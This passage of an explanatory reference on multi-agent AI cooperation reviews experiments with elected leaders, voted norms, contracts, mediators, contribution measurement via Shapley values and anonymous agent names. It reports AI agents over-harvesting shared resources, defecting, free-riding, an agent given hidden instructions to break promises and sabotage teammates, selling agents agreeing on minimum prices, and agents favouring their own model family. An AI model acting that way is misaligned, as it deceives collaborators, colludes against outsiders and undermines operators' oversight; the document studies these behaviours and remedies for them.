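| Appointed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

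Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. Groups with an appointed prosocial leader did even better in this table. Elections are useful mainly when an operator doesn't know which agent would make a good leader, because voters rarely chose competitive candidates.

Voting may not explain all of the improvement, because the groups with elections included candidates instructed to be altruistic or prosocial, while the groups without leaders had no such agents. Some of the improvement could have come from those agents taking less. To isolate the effect of voting, the researchers would need to keep the same agents and remove only the election.

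The restraint was also very uneven. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents with one candidate of each type, the altruistic candidate took 0.3 units per cycle and the competitive one took 6.6. These groups survived partly because some members let others free-ride. A high equality score can also be misleading. Leaderless groups of 20 scored 0.85, compared with 0.70 for groups with elections, but they destroyed the resource in the first cycle.

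Agents can make rules without a leader. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which each agent proposes a norm in a sentence, all of them vote, and everyone sees the winning text. Agents can also give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and they can learn how successful peers behave. They never see the payoff formula, which makes it harder for a model to reproduce a textbook solution.

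Gupta and colleagues first ran the simulation with simple programs instead of language models, and cooperation faded after they switched off punishment. This suggests that a norm needs enforcement, particularly because agents that copy successful peers will copy over-harvesting if it succeeds. With language models, success varied between models. Newer models may also depend less on explicit rules. When van Erven and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated an earlier resource-sharing experiment, stating the limits explicitly helped older models a lot, while newer ones coped better with implicit limits.

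Unlike leaders and norms, which rely on agents choosing to comply, contracts and mediators change what each agent gains by complying. *CoopEval* (2026), a comparison across four games, found that recent models consistently defected when they played only once. It also found that contracts and mediators did more than repetition or reputation to make capable models cooperate.

The four-agent public goods game from the start of this reference shows why contracts and mediators can work. An agent gains 6 tokens by keeping its 10 instead of contributing them. If all four agents have signed a contract that charges non-contributors 7 tokens, keeping the 10 leaves an agent 1 token worse off. A mediator makes the choice for any agent that delegates to it. Suppose it contributes everyone's tokens if all four delegate, and none otherwise. An agent that refuses to delegate then ends up with 10 tokens instead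 of 16.

A contract requires someone to check who contributed and to collect the payment. It also doesn't help outsiders, and may harm them. For example, the selling agents that agreed on minimum prices in Anthropic's experiment could have used a contract to stop each other from undercutting.

### Correction by teammates

Agents might also deal with a bad colleague themselves. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested this in a cooking game in which four GPT-5.4 mini agents had three minutes to make as many soups as possible. In most games, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time, either by promising to do one thing and doing another, by taking over its colleagues' jobs, or by leaving ingredients in inconvenient places. The agent that broke its promises is the closest to a free-rider, although it gained nothing by breaking them.

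Teammates named the culprit in at least 88% of games, whichever way it misbehaved. They less often named it and described the problem in the same message, doing so in 61% of games with the promise-breaker, 54% with the job-taker and 31% with the agent that misplaced ingredients. After detection, teams recovered clearly from the promise-breaker but not from the agent that misplaced ingredients.

Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on both naming the player responsible and diagnosing the problem. This is plausible, since "Player 2 is the problem" doesn't tell the team what to do. But the researchers didn't control what the messages contained, so teams that were already doing well may have had more time to explain.

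The faulty agent could not change its behaviour, so its teammates had to work around it. With the promise-breaker, teammates said in 48.3% of their corrective messages that they would change their own plans, often to do the missing job themselves. This gets the soup made, but it would also let a free-rider leave its work to the others.

When the researchers told agents to identify who was causing each breakdown, teams coped better with the most damaging agent, but teams with no faulty member produced 37.5% less. Even if this extra vigilance gained as many soups in a team with a damaging agent as it lost in a team with no faulty member, it would be worthwhile only if more than half of all teams had such an agent. An operator would do better to investigate after something has gone wrong than to have every agent watch for faults all the time.

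### Measuring contributions

Rewarding agents for what they add removes the benefit of free-riding, provided that someone can measure each agent's contribution. The simplest method is to compare the team's result with and without the agent, as Li, Tian and colleagues did in training.

Measuring each agent's contribution by removing one agent at a time is misleading when two agents do the same job. Suppose a coder writes a program worth $600 without testing and $1,200 with it. Two testers would each find the same bugs, and their work is worth nothing without a program. If only one tester leaves, the value stays at $1,200, so each seems to contribute nothing. But an operator who dismissed both would lose $600.

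The Shapley value, mentioned earlier, avoids this:

Shapley value = average, over all orders of joining, of (team's value just after the agent joins − value just before)

| Order of joining | Coder adds | Tester 1 adds | Tester 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, tester 1, tester 2 | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| Coder, tester 2, tester 1 | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| Tester 1, coder, tester 2 | $1,200 | $0 | $0 |
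| Tester 2, coder, tester 1 | $1,200 | $0 | $0 |
| Tester 1, tester 2, coder | $1,200 | $0 | $0 |
| Tester 2, tester 1, coder | $1,200 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |

The three values add up to the full $1,200. The method also distinguishes an agent that duplicates another's work from one that does nothing. If tester 2 did no work, its Shapley value would be $0 and tester 1's would rise to $300. The simpler method can't distinguish the two cases, because removing tester 2 wouldn't change the total in either.

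The drawback is the number of runs. Ten agents can form 1,023 different teams, while removing agents one at a time takes 11 runs, including one with the full team. The simulated research projects of Kumar and colleagues took a median of 10.4 minutes, so at that speed trying every team once would take about 177 hours of computing, compared with just under two hours for removing agents one at a time. Twenty agents could form more than a million teams. An operator can instead estimate the result by sampling some of the orders at random, but agents' results vary between runs, so each team may need several runs.

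A low value doesn't prove that an agent was free-riding. The orchestrator may have given it a trivial job, or the other agents may have ignored its good work. Removing an agent can also change how the others behave, since they may take over its work.

### Names without group labels

Reputation and correction both depend on agents knowing who did what, so hiding identity completely would make them impossible. An operator could instead hide only each agent's group, by giving the agent a permanent, meaningless name such as A7 and keeping its model family and owner in a log that other agents can't read. Agents could then judge A7 on its record, and developers could still trace errors to a particular model.

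Separate experiments support each half of this idea. Agents without group labels showed almost no favouritism in Lee's simulations or in the teams that Del Giudice and colleagues tested, even though agents in both could recognise each other by lasting individual names. In the two reputation experiments, agents with individual identities but no group labels cooperated. These results suggest that names without labels would reduce both favouritism and free-riding, but testing this would require putting agents from several groups into a game where they can free-ride.

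Removing labels later may not be enough, because Chen's agents could still look up which group A7 had been in. Giving the agents new names would prevent this but also erase their reputations, so an operator should leave labels out from the start. That includes less obvious labels, such as the name "claude-reviewer" or Claude Code's note that a message comes from another Claude session.

Names also have to be hard to replace. If an agent can return under a new name whenever its record turns bad, reputation won't deter it. Market participants could trust newcomers less, but honest newcomers would then be penalised for what others had done.

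Hiding an agent's family also removes information that is sometimes useful, such as a rough guide to a newcomer's reliability. Agents may cooperate more when they know they are dealing with a near-copy, as most of the models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment did. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* groups that finding with research on contracts and mediators. But an agent that cooperates with copies and exploits everyone else is favouring its own family, so outsiders would lose little if that cooperation disappeared.

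### Who can apply the remedies?

Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation use their three levels of shared governance to decide whether to deploy agents at all, and to recognise where its own control ends. Applied to the remedies above, the three levels look roughly like this:

| Remedy | One organisation runs every agent | Shared platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding group labels | Edit the prompts and message headers | Change what profiles show | Filter what one's own agent sees |
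| Reputation | Keep a log | Keep a common record | Needs a shared identity standard |
| Contracts | Rarely needed | The platform can enforce them | Need an outside enforcer |
| Measuring contributions | Rerun the team without some agents | Needs the other members' consent | Impractical |

The Australian report synthesises existing work and doesn't test controls itself. It lists standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on, and no experiment described here has tested such a standard. One option it considers for open environments is tightly restricting what an agent may do. It also describes approval checkpoints, where an agent must stop and wait for permission. A checkpoint could catch an agent overpaying a seller from its own family, but only if the person approving the purchase can see the offers the agent turned down.
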